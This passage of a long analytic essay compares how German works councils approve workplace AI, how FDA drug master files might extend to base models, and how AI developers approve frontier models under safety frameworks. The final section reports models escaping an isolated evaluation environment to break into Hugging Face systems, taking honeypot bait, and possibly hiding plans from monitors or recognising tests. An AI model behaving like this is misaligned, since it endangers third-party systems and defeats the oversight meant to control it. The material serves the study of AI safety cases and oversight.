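IBM's German holding company, with about 7,000 employees at eight sites, negotiated an early AI framework. In 2019 IBM wanted to introduce a system worldwide that would suggest staff pay rises to managers. The group works council, which represents employees across the group's German companies, negotiated a pilot agreement. According to Seibold and Grasy, the talks were tough at times, and the council concluded from them that agreements on single tools would not be enough as more AI arrived. The council already had a framework agreement for IT, which dated from before 2000 and had worked well.

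Talks on the AI framework began the same year with a joint workshop. The two sides studied the technology together and used role play to show the concerns of works councils and the HR department. In the detailed negotiations, which began in autumn 2019, the council drew many of its demands from IBM's own principles for trust and transparency and from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, which an IBM employee had helped write. Management could hardly reject these documents. Frank Remers, who chaired the council, said the trick was to quote the employer and its global head.

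The agreement has no fixed definition of AI. The two sides judge together whether a system counts, and Remers said the council's vote decides in cases of doubt. They can also apply the risk categories to software without AI, so there is less to gain from calling a product something other than AI.

The employer answers a structured set of questions about a system, and the works council then assigns it to one of five categories. Category 1 (no risk) contains systems that do not monitor behaviour or performance. Category 2 (low risk) includes systems that give information only to the employee and their manager. After an assessment, systems in both categories go on a list on the company's intranet. Systems in categories 3 (medium risk) and 4 (high risk) need specific terms, either in a short note or in a more extensive agreement. The employer may not introduce category 5 systems, which include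 those that decide on measures affecting individual employees. In German labour law, these measures cover hiring and transfers.

The two sides argued for a long time about category 5 because management did not want a category that amounted to a ban. In the other four categories, the employer can always hope to reach an agreement or win before the conciliation board. A ban rules out systems that nobody has proposed yet, some of which might be useful. The works council wanted to settle the question in advance so that it would not have to argue repeatedly, perhaps under time pressure, that a machine should not decide on someone's transfer.

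The salary tool suggests pay rises and leaves the decision to the manager. A system that awarded them itself would fall under the ban. But if managers accept every suggestion, the two have much the same effect. The agreement addresses this with rules on what employees must learn about a system and a right to have obviously faulty recommendations corrected. Seibold and Grasy point out that such rules can help a manager judge a suggestion, but the manager still has to make the decision.

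Employees can take critical cases to an AI ethics council. Its members are AI specialists and senior people from the HR department, the works council and the body that represents severely disabled employees. It advises on new systems, mediates in conflicts and monitors whether the company keeps to its principles. The union side wanted to add someone from outside IBM because everyone on the ethics council comes from within the company.

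By November 2022, the parties had not yet needed the stricter parts of the agreement. In Germany, IBM had introduced only systems without high-risk AI, and the ethics council had held mostly theoretical discussions. The parties had intended to adapt the agreement after a year, but they saw no reason to change it. The ban and the extra terms may have discouraged managers from proposing riskier systems, or there may have been none to propose. IBM's experience shows that an employer will sign a ban, but it provides little evidence of how well the five categories sort real systems.

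Risky HR tools may be rare elsewhere too. In the Bitkom survey that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, companies used AI mostly in customer contact (88 percent) and far less often in HR (14 percent). But customer-contact tools can also record how each employee performs, so the middle categories probably matter more in practice than the ban.

IBM's works council also had two advantages that most works councils lack. The company sells AI, and management wanted an agreement that would show German customers they could introduce such products with their own works councils' consent. The works council's negotiating team also included three software developers, so it did without outside experts.

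### Deutsche Telekom's joint board

IBM's agreement relies heavily on fixed categories. Deutsche Telekom also grades systems by risk, but it puts more weight on the Digi-Board, a permanent joint body with equal numbers of management and employee representatives. Ranft and Wannöffel report that the board meets every four weeks. It rates how critical each planned AI system is for employees and can approve or reject the system. It can also discuss whether to tighten the rating of a system already in use.

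The Digi-Board began at Telekom's service subsidiary, where the parties extended its remit to AI in 2020. In October 2022 the group's management and works council signed an AI manifesto that sets out common principles, risk classes and a joint body for the whole group. The manifesto treats AI as something that can keep changing after introduction, so the parties do not expect to settle everything when they first approve a system.

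The employer informs the group works council about a planned system, and the council helps prepare a profile of it. If they find nothing that needs regulating, usually at the lowest level, they close the profile and the existing group agreement on IT applies. From the second level upwards, they typically renegotiate parts of that agreement. Telekom adopted this method because negotiating a new works agreement for every technology took too long. An amendment prompted by one system can also apply to later ones, which saves work but means that a careless concession can affect those systems too.

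Telekom's management also has to disclose its plans for digital technology early, so the works council can raise concerns before a specific product is under discussion. The council treats its veto as a fallback for cases where these discussions reveal a risk to employees.

| | Model in Gehrmann and colleagues | IBM Germany | Deutsche Telekom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades the system? | The employer proposes a grade on the fact sheet | The works council, from the employer's answers | A joint body with equal numbers |
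| Lowest grade | Notice to the works council | Assessment and entry on an intranet list | The existing IT agreement applies |
| Middle grades | An AI committee releases it | Specific terms in a note or agreement | The parties renegotiate parts of the IT agreement |
| Highest grade | The central works council releases it | Ban | Renegotiation; the joint body can reject the system |

Who grades a system matters because an employer has an obvious interest in a low grade. IBM's method removes that problem but gives the works council more to do, and Seibold and Grasy acknowledge that there are too many IT systems for the council to examine them all closely. A joint body shares the work but needs members who have time to meet every month. Ranft and Wannöffel attribute Telekom's arrangement partly to traditions from the former state postal service and doubt that many smaller companies have comparable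 resources.

### Who bears the delay

Under the statute alone, an employer can't introduce a tool that needs the works council's consent until the council agrees or the conciliation board rules. Waiting mainly hurts the employer, which gives the council bargaining power. An analysis from the Munich labour law centre ZAAR calls this a dilemma, because the more urgently the employer needs consent, the stronger the council's position becomes, and the employer can get consent quickly only by making concessions. Some concessions have nothing to do with the purpose of the council's consent right, such as better shift bonuses that a council might demand in return for approving a scheduling tool. Such deals seldom reach a court, because each includes an unspoken promise not to challenge it.

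Under the bayme vbm template, delay puts pressure on the works council instead. The template requires a works agreement for any AI system that triggers co-determination or that the AI Act classes as high-risk. But its standard wording lets the employer introduce the system provisionally while the two sides negotiate that agreement, and a similar clause covers updates. Employees can therefore be working with the system before the works council has agreed to any conditions.

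Suppose the employer introduces a program that ranks call-centre staff by how quickly they close cases. The statute lets the works council refuse until the ranking is anonymous, but the template's standard wording lets managers see the names from the first day. If the parties disagree about how the framework applies, they can set up a mediation body, which has a month to meet and another month to find a solution before they turn to the conciliation board. Managers may have used the ranking for two months by then, and the standard wording sets no end date for provisional use. The board can still impose conditions, but the company will have trained staff and reorganised work around the program.

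The template also offers alternatives in square brackets. The parties can agree that talks do suspend the introduction for a certain period, refer the matter to a mediation body, or submit voluntarily to the conciliation board. The standard wording is probably best understood as an employer's opening offer.

Ranft and Wannöffel put the assessment first. Management has to complete the documents before the purchase and show how the system would change work, which groups of employees it would affect and what risks it brings. A commission with two members from each side and the company's data protection officer examines the documents and makes recommendations. If its vote is tied, it votes again within 14 days and then passes the matter to management and the works council. Those two decide whether the existing rules are enough or the system needs its own works agreement.

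For all but the lowest risk class, their template also provides for a pilot of up to three months, which the parties can extend once by up to three more. The pilot ends with a joint review of the results, including any effect on jobs. In their commentary, Ranft and Wannöffel call piloting necessary because people can't fully predict the effects of an AI system. But the clause itself provides for a pilot only where there is a need for one, so an employer can argue that a particular tool needs none.

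Both templates allow some use before the final decision and differ mainly in what happens when time runs out. At the end of a pilot, an employer who wants to continue with a tool subject to the veto needs the works council's consent, which puts the employer back under pressure. With open-ended provisional use, the employer can keep using the tool. A pilot still weakens the works council a little, because after six months colleagues may like the tool and resent losing it, but the council can also negotiate with evidence about the tool that it could not have had at the start.

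An agreement on staffing decisions at the union ver.di suggests a compromise. According to Omnilex (2016), ver.di, as the employer, could carry out a decision provisionally if it considered this urgent, but had to inform its works council immediately. If the council disputed the urgency, ver.di could keep the measure in place only if the dispute went to the conciliation board within three days. The board could rule on the urgency first. A similar clause for AI would let an employer install an urgently needed security tool without letting it put off the dispute for months.

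A works council that accepts provisional introduction gives up its leverage over every future tool before it knows what those tools will be, so it can reasonably ask for a lot in return. It might insist that provisional use ends after eight weeks unless the two sides have agreed or the conciliation board has ruled, and that HR tools are never used provisionally. A deadline would also reduce the employer's legal risk, because without one the works council could argue that the employer has obtained the final decision that the Federal Labour Court said it may not have.

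### How common these agreements are

AI rules have spread quickly in German companies, though most companies still have none of their own. Ranft and Wannöffel cite surveys by Martin Krzywdzinski and Philip Wotschack at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. The share of companies with IT rules that also cover AI rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025, and the share with dedicated AI rules rose from 2 to 13 percent. Some of these rules may be company policies rather than works agreements. In 2024, only 3 percent of service companies and 1 percent of manufacturers had a works agreement specifically on AI.

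Some evidence links works council involvement to greater acceptance of AI. In about half of the workplaces surveyed, management regularly involved the works council in planning and introducing AI, and the two sides had few conflicts over it. Employees there accepted AI more readily than in the other half, where management did not regularly involve the council and the two sides disagreed more about pilots, data protection and performance monitoring. However, the cooperative workplaces were mostly larger and often in IT, finance or technical services, where people may already be more comfortable with AI. Krzywdzinski also gives considerable weight to long-standing relations between management and works councils, and good relations may produce both the agreement and the acceptance.

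A separate survey of 2,002 employees by Sabine Pfeiffer found that they trusted works councils more than management, unions or politicians to introduce AI in employees' interests. Trust and acceptance are useful to an employer, but they are weak evidence that a framework catches harmful tools, because employees may trust a works council that has never had time to read the fact sheets. Ranft and Wannöffel see this lack of time especially in small and medium-sized companies, where few or no council members have paid release from their ordinary jobs. A framework saves such a council much negotiation, but somebody still has to check whether the employer's risk grades are right.

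## How drug master files let many approvals share one body of evidence

A supplier creates a drug master file by submitting documents about an ingredient to the FDA. The agency gives the file a number, which drug makers can cite for years. The number does not mean that the FDA has approved the ingredient, so drug makers who cite it are not relying on an earlier approval. A works council, by contrast, does consent in advance when it agrees that certain tools can go live after a notice.

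A master file contains evidence but is not itself approved, and the FDA may never have reviewed it. Under the federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the agency ordinarily reviews a file only in connection with an application that relies on it. AgencyIQ's *Draft FDA guidance clarifies a new process to boost competition* puts the number of files in the tens of thousands.

Some generic drugs are an exception. FDA guidance describes cases in which the holder of an ingredient file can ask the agency to assess the file before the drug maker applies, though the drug maker still has to apply.

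### One supplier and several drug makers

Suppose a company makes the active ingredient of a blood pressure pill and sells it to several generic manufacturers. Its master file describes how it makes the ingredient, in which plants, and how it controls quality. Because the customers make generics, the supplier pays the FDA a one-time fee, about $95,000 in fiscal 2025. The file must also pass the completeness check before the FDA lists it for generic applications to cite. The FDA can still find the file inadequate after that, for example if a test report shows too much of an impurity.

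The supplier next signs a letter of authorisation for its first customer. It submits one copy to its own file and sends another to the customer, who includes it in the drug application. A missing letter stalls the customer's review. Each customer needs its own letter, and so does a company that cites its own file. Under the FDA biologics centre's procedure, a drug maker cannot avoid this requirement by citing another company's application that cites the file.

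The wording of the letter can delay a drug's approval. Johnson gives the example of a supplier that adds a second plant to its file. One customer buys only from the first plant, but its letter covers the whole file, so the FDA assumes that the customer uses both. Because no inspector has visited the second plant, the agency declines to approve the customer's drug. The supplier solves the problem by writing a new letter that names only the first plant.

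Reviewers assess the file for the particular drug, because an ingredient pure enough for a tablet may not be pure enough for an injection. If they find the file inadequate, the biologics centre sends the supplier a letter describing the deficiencies. The centre tells the drug maker that the file does not support the application and may mention the general subject of the deficiencies, but it withholds the details. Reviewers also typically write separate internal memos on the file and on the application, so that the supplier's secrets aren't disclosed if somebody requests the agency's records.

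When a second manufacturer cites the file, reviewers at the biologics centre examine the current version, with all its amendments, for the new application. They can presumably consult the earlier memo, but they do not treat the earlier decision as settling the new one. The surest saving of work is therefore for the companies, which do not have to document the same process again for each drug.

The supplier also has duties for as long as the file exists. If it switches to a different solvent, for example, the biologics centre requires it to notify affected customers in advance, with enough detail for each to decide how to report the change for its own product. The supplier should also send an annual report listing the year's changes and everyone who may currently cite the file. If it neglects these reports and ignores reminders, the FDA can close the file or take action on other companies'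 applications that rely on it.

### What the drug maker cannot check

The drug maker cannot read the file, so it has to check the ingredient in other ways, such as testing each delivery and asking to visit the plant. But the supplier decides how much of the process to reveal, and tests on the finished ingredient mostly find the impurities that somebody thought to look for.

In the summer of 2018, regulators announced that the blood pressure drug valsartan from the Chinese supplier Zhejiang Huahai contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency linked the impurity to changes the supplier had made to its manufacturing process in 2012. Manufacturers in many countries had bought Huahai's valsartan to make their pills and had to recall them. Routine tests had not covered NDMA because nobody expected the process to produce it.

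When the supplier is the only company that knows the whole process, fewer people can notice a mistake. Secrecy is not a full explanation, though, because regulators could ask for details of the process that drug makers could not see, and they missed the problem too.

### Two arrangements that grant something in advance

One European system does include a decision on the ingredient itself. The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare (EDQM), a body of the Council of Europe, assesses the supplier's confidential dossier. It issues a *certificate of suitability* if it is satisfied that the published European quality standard is enough to control the purity of that supplier's ingredient. A drug maker includes the certificate in its application, and the national authority normally relies on it instead of assessing the dossier again. This saves regulators more work than a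 master file does, although the authority still has to decide whether to approve the drug.

Zhejiang Huahai's certificate for valsartan did not prevent the contamination. But once the problem was known, the EDQM could suspend the certificate, which affected every drug maker that relied on it.

The American arrangement is newer and covers the technology behind a drug. Congress created the *platform technology designation* in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, for well-understood methods that several drugs can use, such as a way of delivering genes into cells. The technology must already be part of an approved drug. According to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA's Draft Guidance on Platform Technology Designation*, a company seeking the designation must also show that other drugs could use the technology without harming quality, manufacturing or safety, and that it is reasonably likely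 to make the review and either development or manufacturing significantly more efficient. The company can then reuse information it has already submitted about the technology when it applies for approval of another drug.

It is unclear how much the designation adds. In its draft guidance of May 2024, the FDA acknowledged that it already lets companies draw on knowledge from their own earlier applications, and that they don't need a designation to do so. *Industry seeks clarity on FDA's platform technology designation program* (Eglovitch, 2024) reported that the industry broadly supported the draft but wanted to know more about the process, the timelines and who would qualify. Two years later, BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* still described the guidance as a draft and raised doubts about how much companies would benefit.

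The designation's best-known use was for a modified virus that carries genes into muscle cells. The FDA granted it to Sarepta Therapeutics in June 2025 and revoked it in July, after three people who had received gene therapies based on that virus died of acute liver failure. The agency concluded that the evidence no longer showed that the technology could be used in several drugs without making them less safe. It separately asked Sarepta to stop shipping its approved therapy and halted clinical trials of others. Revoking a designation ends the shortcut for future drugs, but the regulator still has to find and reconsider the products that already use the technology.

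### From ingredients to base models

Many AI products, like the blood pressure pill, contain a component made by another company. A company that sells a medical chatbot often rents the underlying model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google, and thousands of other products may run on the same *base model*, which the FDA calls a foundation model. The chatbot company may not know what data the developer used to train the model, how the developer tested it or when the developer will change it. If the chatbot needs approval, the company has to answer questions about a model it cannot inspect.

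The lawyer Brigid Bondoc, speaking to MedTech Dive in September 2026, compared this to a drug in a gel capsule whose manufacturer will not disclose the ingredients. A master file lets the regulator see them anyway. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) proposed the same solution for companies that use other firms' AI models to develop drugs. The idea had apparently come up at the FDA by 2024, when, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency's meeting minutes included a suggestion to use a master file for a model that was part of another company's device.

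The FDA took up the idea publicly on 18 August 2026, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), model developers could voluntarily submit a *Foundation Model Device Master File*, which device makers could cite with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health-related tests and for different groups of patients, and the developer's commitments about updates. As with drugs, the file would not clear the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

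So far this is only a proposal. On the page for its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the ideas fit within the agency's existing legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing views. No developer of a major base model appears to have announced such a file.

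There would also be few applications to cite a master file. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a tool from the company UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules govern the treatment. A master file saves work only when many applicants cite it, so it would not save much yet. Suzanne Levy Friedman, another lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, said that until the agency clarifies what it will require, companies are concentrating on products that don't need its approval.

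### How much of the work could be shared

The savings would depend on how much of the evidence concerns the base model rather than the product. Suppose, using invented figures, that twenty companies build devices on one model, and that each needs 100 hours to document the model and 400 hours to test its own device. Working separately, they would spend 20 × 500 = 10,000 hours. With a shared file, they would spend 100 + (20 × 400) = 8,100 hours, a saving of 19 percent. If the proportions were reversed, as they might be for a simple ingredient, the total would fall to 400 + (20 × 100) = 2,400 hours, a saving of 76 percent.

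AI devices are probably closer to the first case. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the agency wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, since the model alone does not determine how it behaves. The instructions a company gives the model, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the use also matter. The paper's examples include low-risk advice on hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash and high-risk advice on adjusting an insulin dose. The same model could give both, but a reviewer would learn little about the quality of its insulin advice from a good average score on medical questions.

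The analogy still holds, because the FDA also judges a drug ingredient in the context of each drug. Reviewers could still use a model file to decide what to examine. If it showed that the model often misread doses in patients' spoken descriptions, they could ask the maker of an insulin app to test for that error. Without the file, the reviewers and the app's maker might not think to test for it. Hours saved may therefore be the wrong measure for AI, because much of this information would otherwise never reach the regulator.

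The confidentiality rules would need to change, however. When the FDA finds a fault in an ingredient file, it tells the supplier, who is usually the one able to correct it. With AI, the best remedy might be a check that the device maker adds to its own product, such as a screen where the patient confirms the dose. A device maker who learns only that the file is inadequate cannot design that check. Europe's version of the master file for drug ingredients has one part that the drug maker can read and another that only regulators can. A model file could list known failures in the first part and keep the architecture and training data in the second.

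American rules on biological drugs, such as vaccines and antibodies, suggest a more serious objection. Since March 2024, the FDA's regulations have stated explicitly that, with certain exceptions, a licence application for a biological drug cannot rely on a master file for information about the active substance or the finished drug. The agency expects a licence holder to know and control how its product is made, because small changes in the process can alter the drug in ways that tests may miss. A base model seems closer to a biological drug than to a gel capsule, because it is the most important part of many AI products and nobody can fully predict its behaviour from its description. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to AI, it would accept model files as background but not as a substitute for the device maker's own knowledge.

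### Models that change after filing

A drug maker can hold a delivery of an ingredient until the test results come back, but a device maker that uses an AI model over the internet may have no chance to retest its device before an update takes effect. If the developer replaces the model overnight, patients may be using the new version the next morning. Covington reports that the FDA is asking how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls.

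The master file holder's duty to notify customers would help here, especially if developers had to give notice before each change and explain it in enough detail for a device maker to decide what to retest. A contract could also let the device maker stay on a fixed version until it had finished retesting. But a developer that updates its model every few weeks might send so many notices that customers stop reading them carefully. Change plans, in which the FDA accepts certain modifications in advance, would ease some of this burden, although device makers can hardly describe changes that another company has not yet planned.

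A device maker should also check for changes that nobody announces. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared, suggested to the FDA in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a standard test every night. This would catch a model that suddenly performs worse on the test, but it could miss a rarer failure, just as routine tests on valsartan missed NDMA. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that a device's performance may drift even without a distinct change, whereas existing quality rules call for fresh verification when the manufacturer changes the design.

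The scope of the letter of authorisation would matter as much as it does for drugs. A developer might describe several versions of its model in one file, some of them barely tested for medical use. If the letter covered the whole file, and the FDA treated the file as it treats drug master files, the agency could count the lack of testing against a device that never uses those versions. A letter that named the exact version would avoid this, but the developer would have to issue a new one each time the device maker switched versions.

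### Who would file

An ingredient supplier has a strong reason to submit a master file, because drug makers are its customers and need the file to get their products approved. A large AI developer may earn very little from medical devices. Innolitics quotes the FDA's observation that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency asked for ideas on what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics expects that some developers could use such disclosures to attract device makers. That is plausible for companies that specialise in health care, but a general-purpose developer could reasonably decide that the sales do not justify the work or added scrutiny.

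Device makers could put some pressure on developers to file by choosing models that have files. The FDA could add more pressure by asking for extra testing when a device relies on a model without one. Filing would remain legally voluntary but become harder to avoid. This might also favour the largest developers, who can most easily afford the paperwork, and leave device makers with fewer models to choose from.

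Organisations outside medicine can use a simpler version without waiting for a regulator. Suppose a German company's meeting assistant, translation tool and recruitment assistant all run on the same base model. The employer could keep one file with the developer's documentation, the data processing location and the model's known weaknesses, and cite it in each tool's fact sheet. The works council would read the shared material once and spend its time on how each tool affects employees. Because the council represents those employees, it should see the file itself, whereas a drug maker sees only a letter.

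The employer should also adopt the drug rules' practice of listing everyone who relies on the file. If the developer announces in March that it will withdraw the model in June, the employer can immediately see which three approvals depend on it. The employer should record the model version each tool uses, since the translation tool may have moved to a newer version while the recruitment assistant still uses the old one.

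## Approving one model under an AI company's safety framework

An employer's file on a base model starts with documents from the developer. The developer writes many of them while deciding whether to approve that model for release under its safety framework. Unlike an employer or a drug supplier, the developer applies rules it wrote itself, often to a model more capable than any that existed when it wrote them.

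### What three companies settle in advance

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could commit serious sabotage in places that rely on them heavily, and one covers AI that could automate research. For each threshold, the policy describes what a developer should be able to argue. At the lower weapons threshold, the argument is that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

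The policy mostly doesn't specify which tests and safeguards will support that argument. Earlier versions were more specific, but Anthropic came to regard lists of controls for future models as too rigid. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the Board to approve them before each change. In Kaplow's terms, the company moved from something like a rule towards a standard. It can now update its tests as its models change, but its executives also have more discretion over what counts as passing.

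The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must also have such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The framework therefore specifies when safeguards are required but not how much risk may remain.

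OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise this framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach that combined safeguards for training and deployment. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, so it judged its model Astra under the 2025 thresholds and the stricter security rules it had adopted over the summer. The company keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties.

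The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in advance | Four thresholds and the argument that each calls for | Two levels and the stage at which safeguards must work | Critical capability levels and the need for a safety case |
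| Left to the decision on a model | Tests, most safeguards, and whether the benefits justify the risk | The choice of safeguards, and whether they reduce the risk enough | The content of the safety case, and whether it is adequate |
| Who advises and decides | Internal experts draft and staff comment; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; the company's leadership decides; a board committee oversees | An internal governance body decides |

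### From a suspicion to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model acted through software tools. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have kept running a possibly dangerous model on systems it had secured for weaker ones.

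A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known security flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. A perfect score cannot show how much more a model could do, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text. It also discovered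 two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

Both benchmarks start from known flaws, but the first condition is about unknown ones, so an assessment by human experts provided more direct evidence. Astra found flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them so that an HTML file, once opened, could run commands on the user's computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

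The condition refers to "many" systems, but these examples cover only one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that two systems do not count as "many". OpenAI chose the stricter reading, although the wording alone did not require it.

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. For this reason, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to draw out a model's full abilities among the elements that companies' policies share. OpenAI's published results for Astra reflect the access it gives approved security specialists, because the ordinary version would have refused some of the work. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the public log of its policy that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. It thought it unlikely that it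 had underestimated its models by much.

Even good tests sometimes leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 even though the model was officially below the threshold. Like OpenAI in August, Anthropic did the extra work when it was no longer sure that a model was below the threshold. This is a sensible rule for any framework with thresholds, because reviewers are most likely to be wrong about models close to them.

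### Safeguards against users and against the model

Once Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using the model to attack well-defended systems, and against the model attacking such systems without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably, as a defense against criminals. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement would not be enough on its own, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts.

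OpenAI therefore adds classifiers, which are separate programs that check for signs of misuse. For users it considers high-risk, it also looks for patterns across several conversations and refuses a broader range of requests. At launch, only a small group of testers was to have access to Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend that access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

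In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI later took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added *honeypots*, which give a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its proposed actions.

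A record with no failures is encouraging, but how much it proves depends on the number of tests. A model that attacks in 3 percent of cases would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 tests without an attack. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which would weaken this kind of evidence as models become more dangerous.

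OpenAI also monitors Astra in public use, with classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computing power. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring in its research environment used about 20 percent as much as running the monitored models. The classifiers also sometimes stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a person working in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding tool Codex may be able to review a suspicious action, but a task that runs through another company's software ends without that option. A hospital whose overnight data transfer is stopped might reasonably ask for an exception, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to loosen a safeguard that formed part of the case for release.

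### How a safety case is built

OpenAI's announcement gives its reasons for releasing Astra, but readers have to work out which evidence supports which conclusion. A safety case makes these connections explicit. It starts with a claim about a system in a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument that the evidence is good enough to support each one.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful AI, a developer might also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The argument from inability is the simplest because a model that cannot write a working attack is safe in this respect, whatever it or its users intend. OpenAI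 could no longer make that argument once it found that Astra met the Critical threshold, so it had to rely on control and trustworthiness.

The table sketches a short safety case from the evidence that OpenAI published about Astra. The arrangement is illustrative and not OpenAI's own. The safety case's main claim is that OpenAI can release Astra to the public, with advanced security work open only to approved users, without an unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm.

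| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ordinary users cannot use Astra for serious attacks | The model refuses, and classifiers catch much of what it does not refuse | 91.5 percent refusals in jailbreak tests; attacks by OpenAI's own testers | A new jailbreak that gets past both layers |
| B. Astra will not attack systems on its own | OpenAI trained it to respect security limits | No attempts in the honeypot tests | Astra may recognise tests |
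| C. If Astra does attack, monitoring will stop it in time | Classifiers check its reasoning and actions | Tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor | Astra may leave its plans out of its written reasoning |
| D. Approved users will not misuse their access | The group is small and OpenAI checks its members | Records of the checks and of account security | A criminal may steal an account |

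An attack that Astra starts itself can cause harm only if claims B and C are both false. Suppose B has a 5 percent chance of being false and C has a 10 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.5 percent. But a model that hides its plans well might both pass the honeypot tests and escape the monitor. If C were false whenever B was, the chance would be 5 percent, ten times higher. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a single trait of the model could defeat both safeguards.

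A and D do not support each other in this way, since an attacker needs to get past only one of them. If each is 95 percent likely to hold, and B and C have a 0.5 percent chance of failing together, the main claim is about 90 percent likely to hold, assuming independence. Each part of the case sounds fairly safe, but a 10 percent chance of being wrong about severe harm is high. These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely, but the calculation still helps show where more evidence would be most useful.

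The developer also has to say how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Employees' representatives take part in that decision when a works council reviews a tool, but the people whose computers an attacker might target usually have no part in a developer's review of its own model.

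Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), researchers at the University of York, want to rethink the foundations of safety cases as AI researchers use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they tie each safety case to a given context, which is difficult to do for general-purpose models. An engineer who writes a safety case for a railway signal knows which line it will control and which trains will pass. Astra might help a student with homework and also run a bank's software unattended. Its developer cannot describe every use, so it has to argue from the general behaviour of the model and its safeguards, and neither may have been tested in the setting where something goes wrong.

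OpenAI's own account partly supports the criticism. The company says it is difficult to match the safety cases of aviation or nuclear power because new complexity appears at each level of AI capability. It nevertheless thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from trial and reward. A developer would then have to make its argument while the model was still changing, before much of the evidence in the table existed.

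### Who reviews the argument, and for how long

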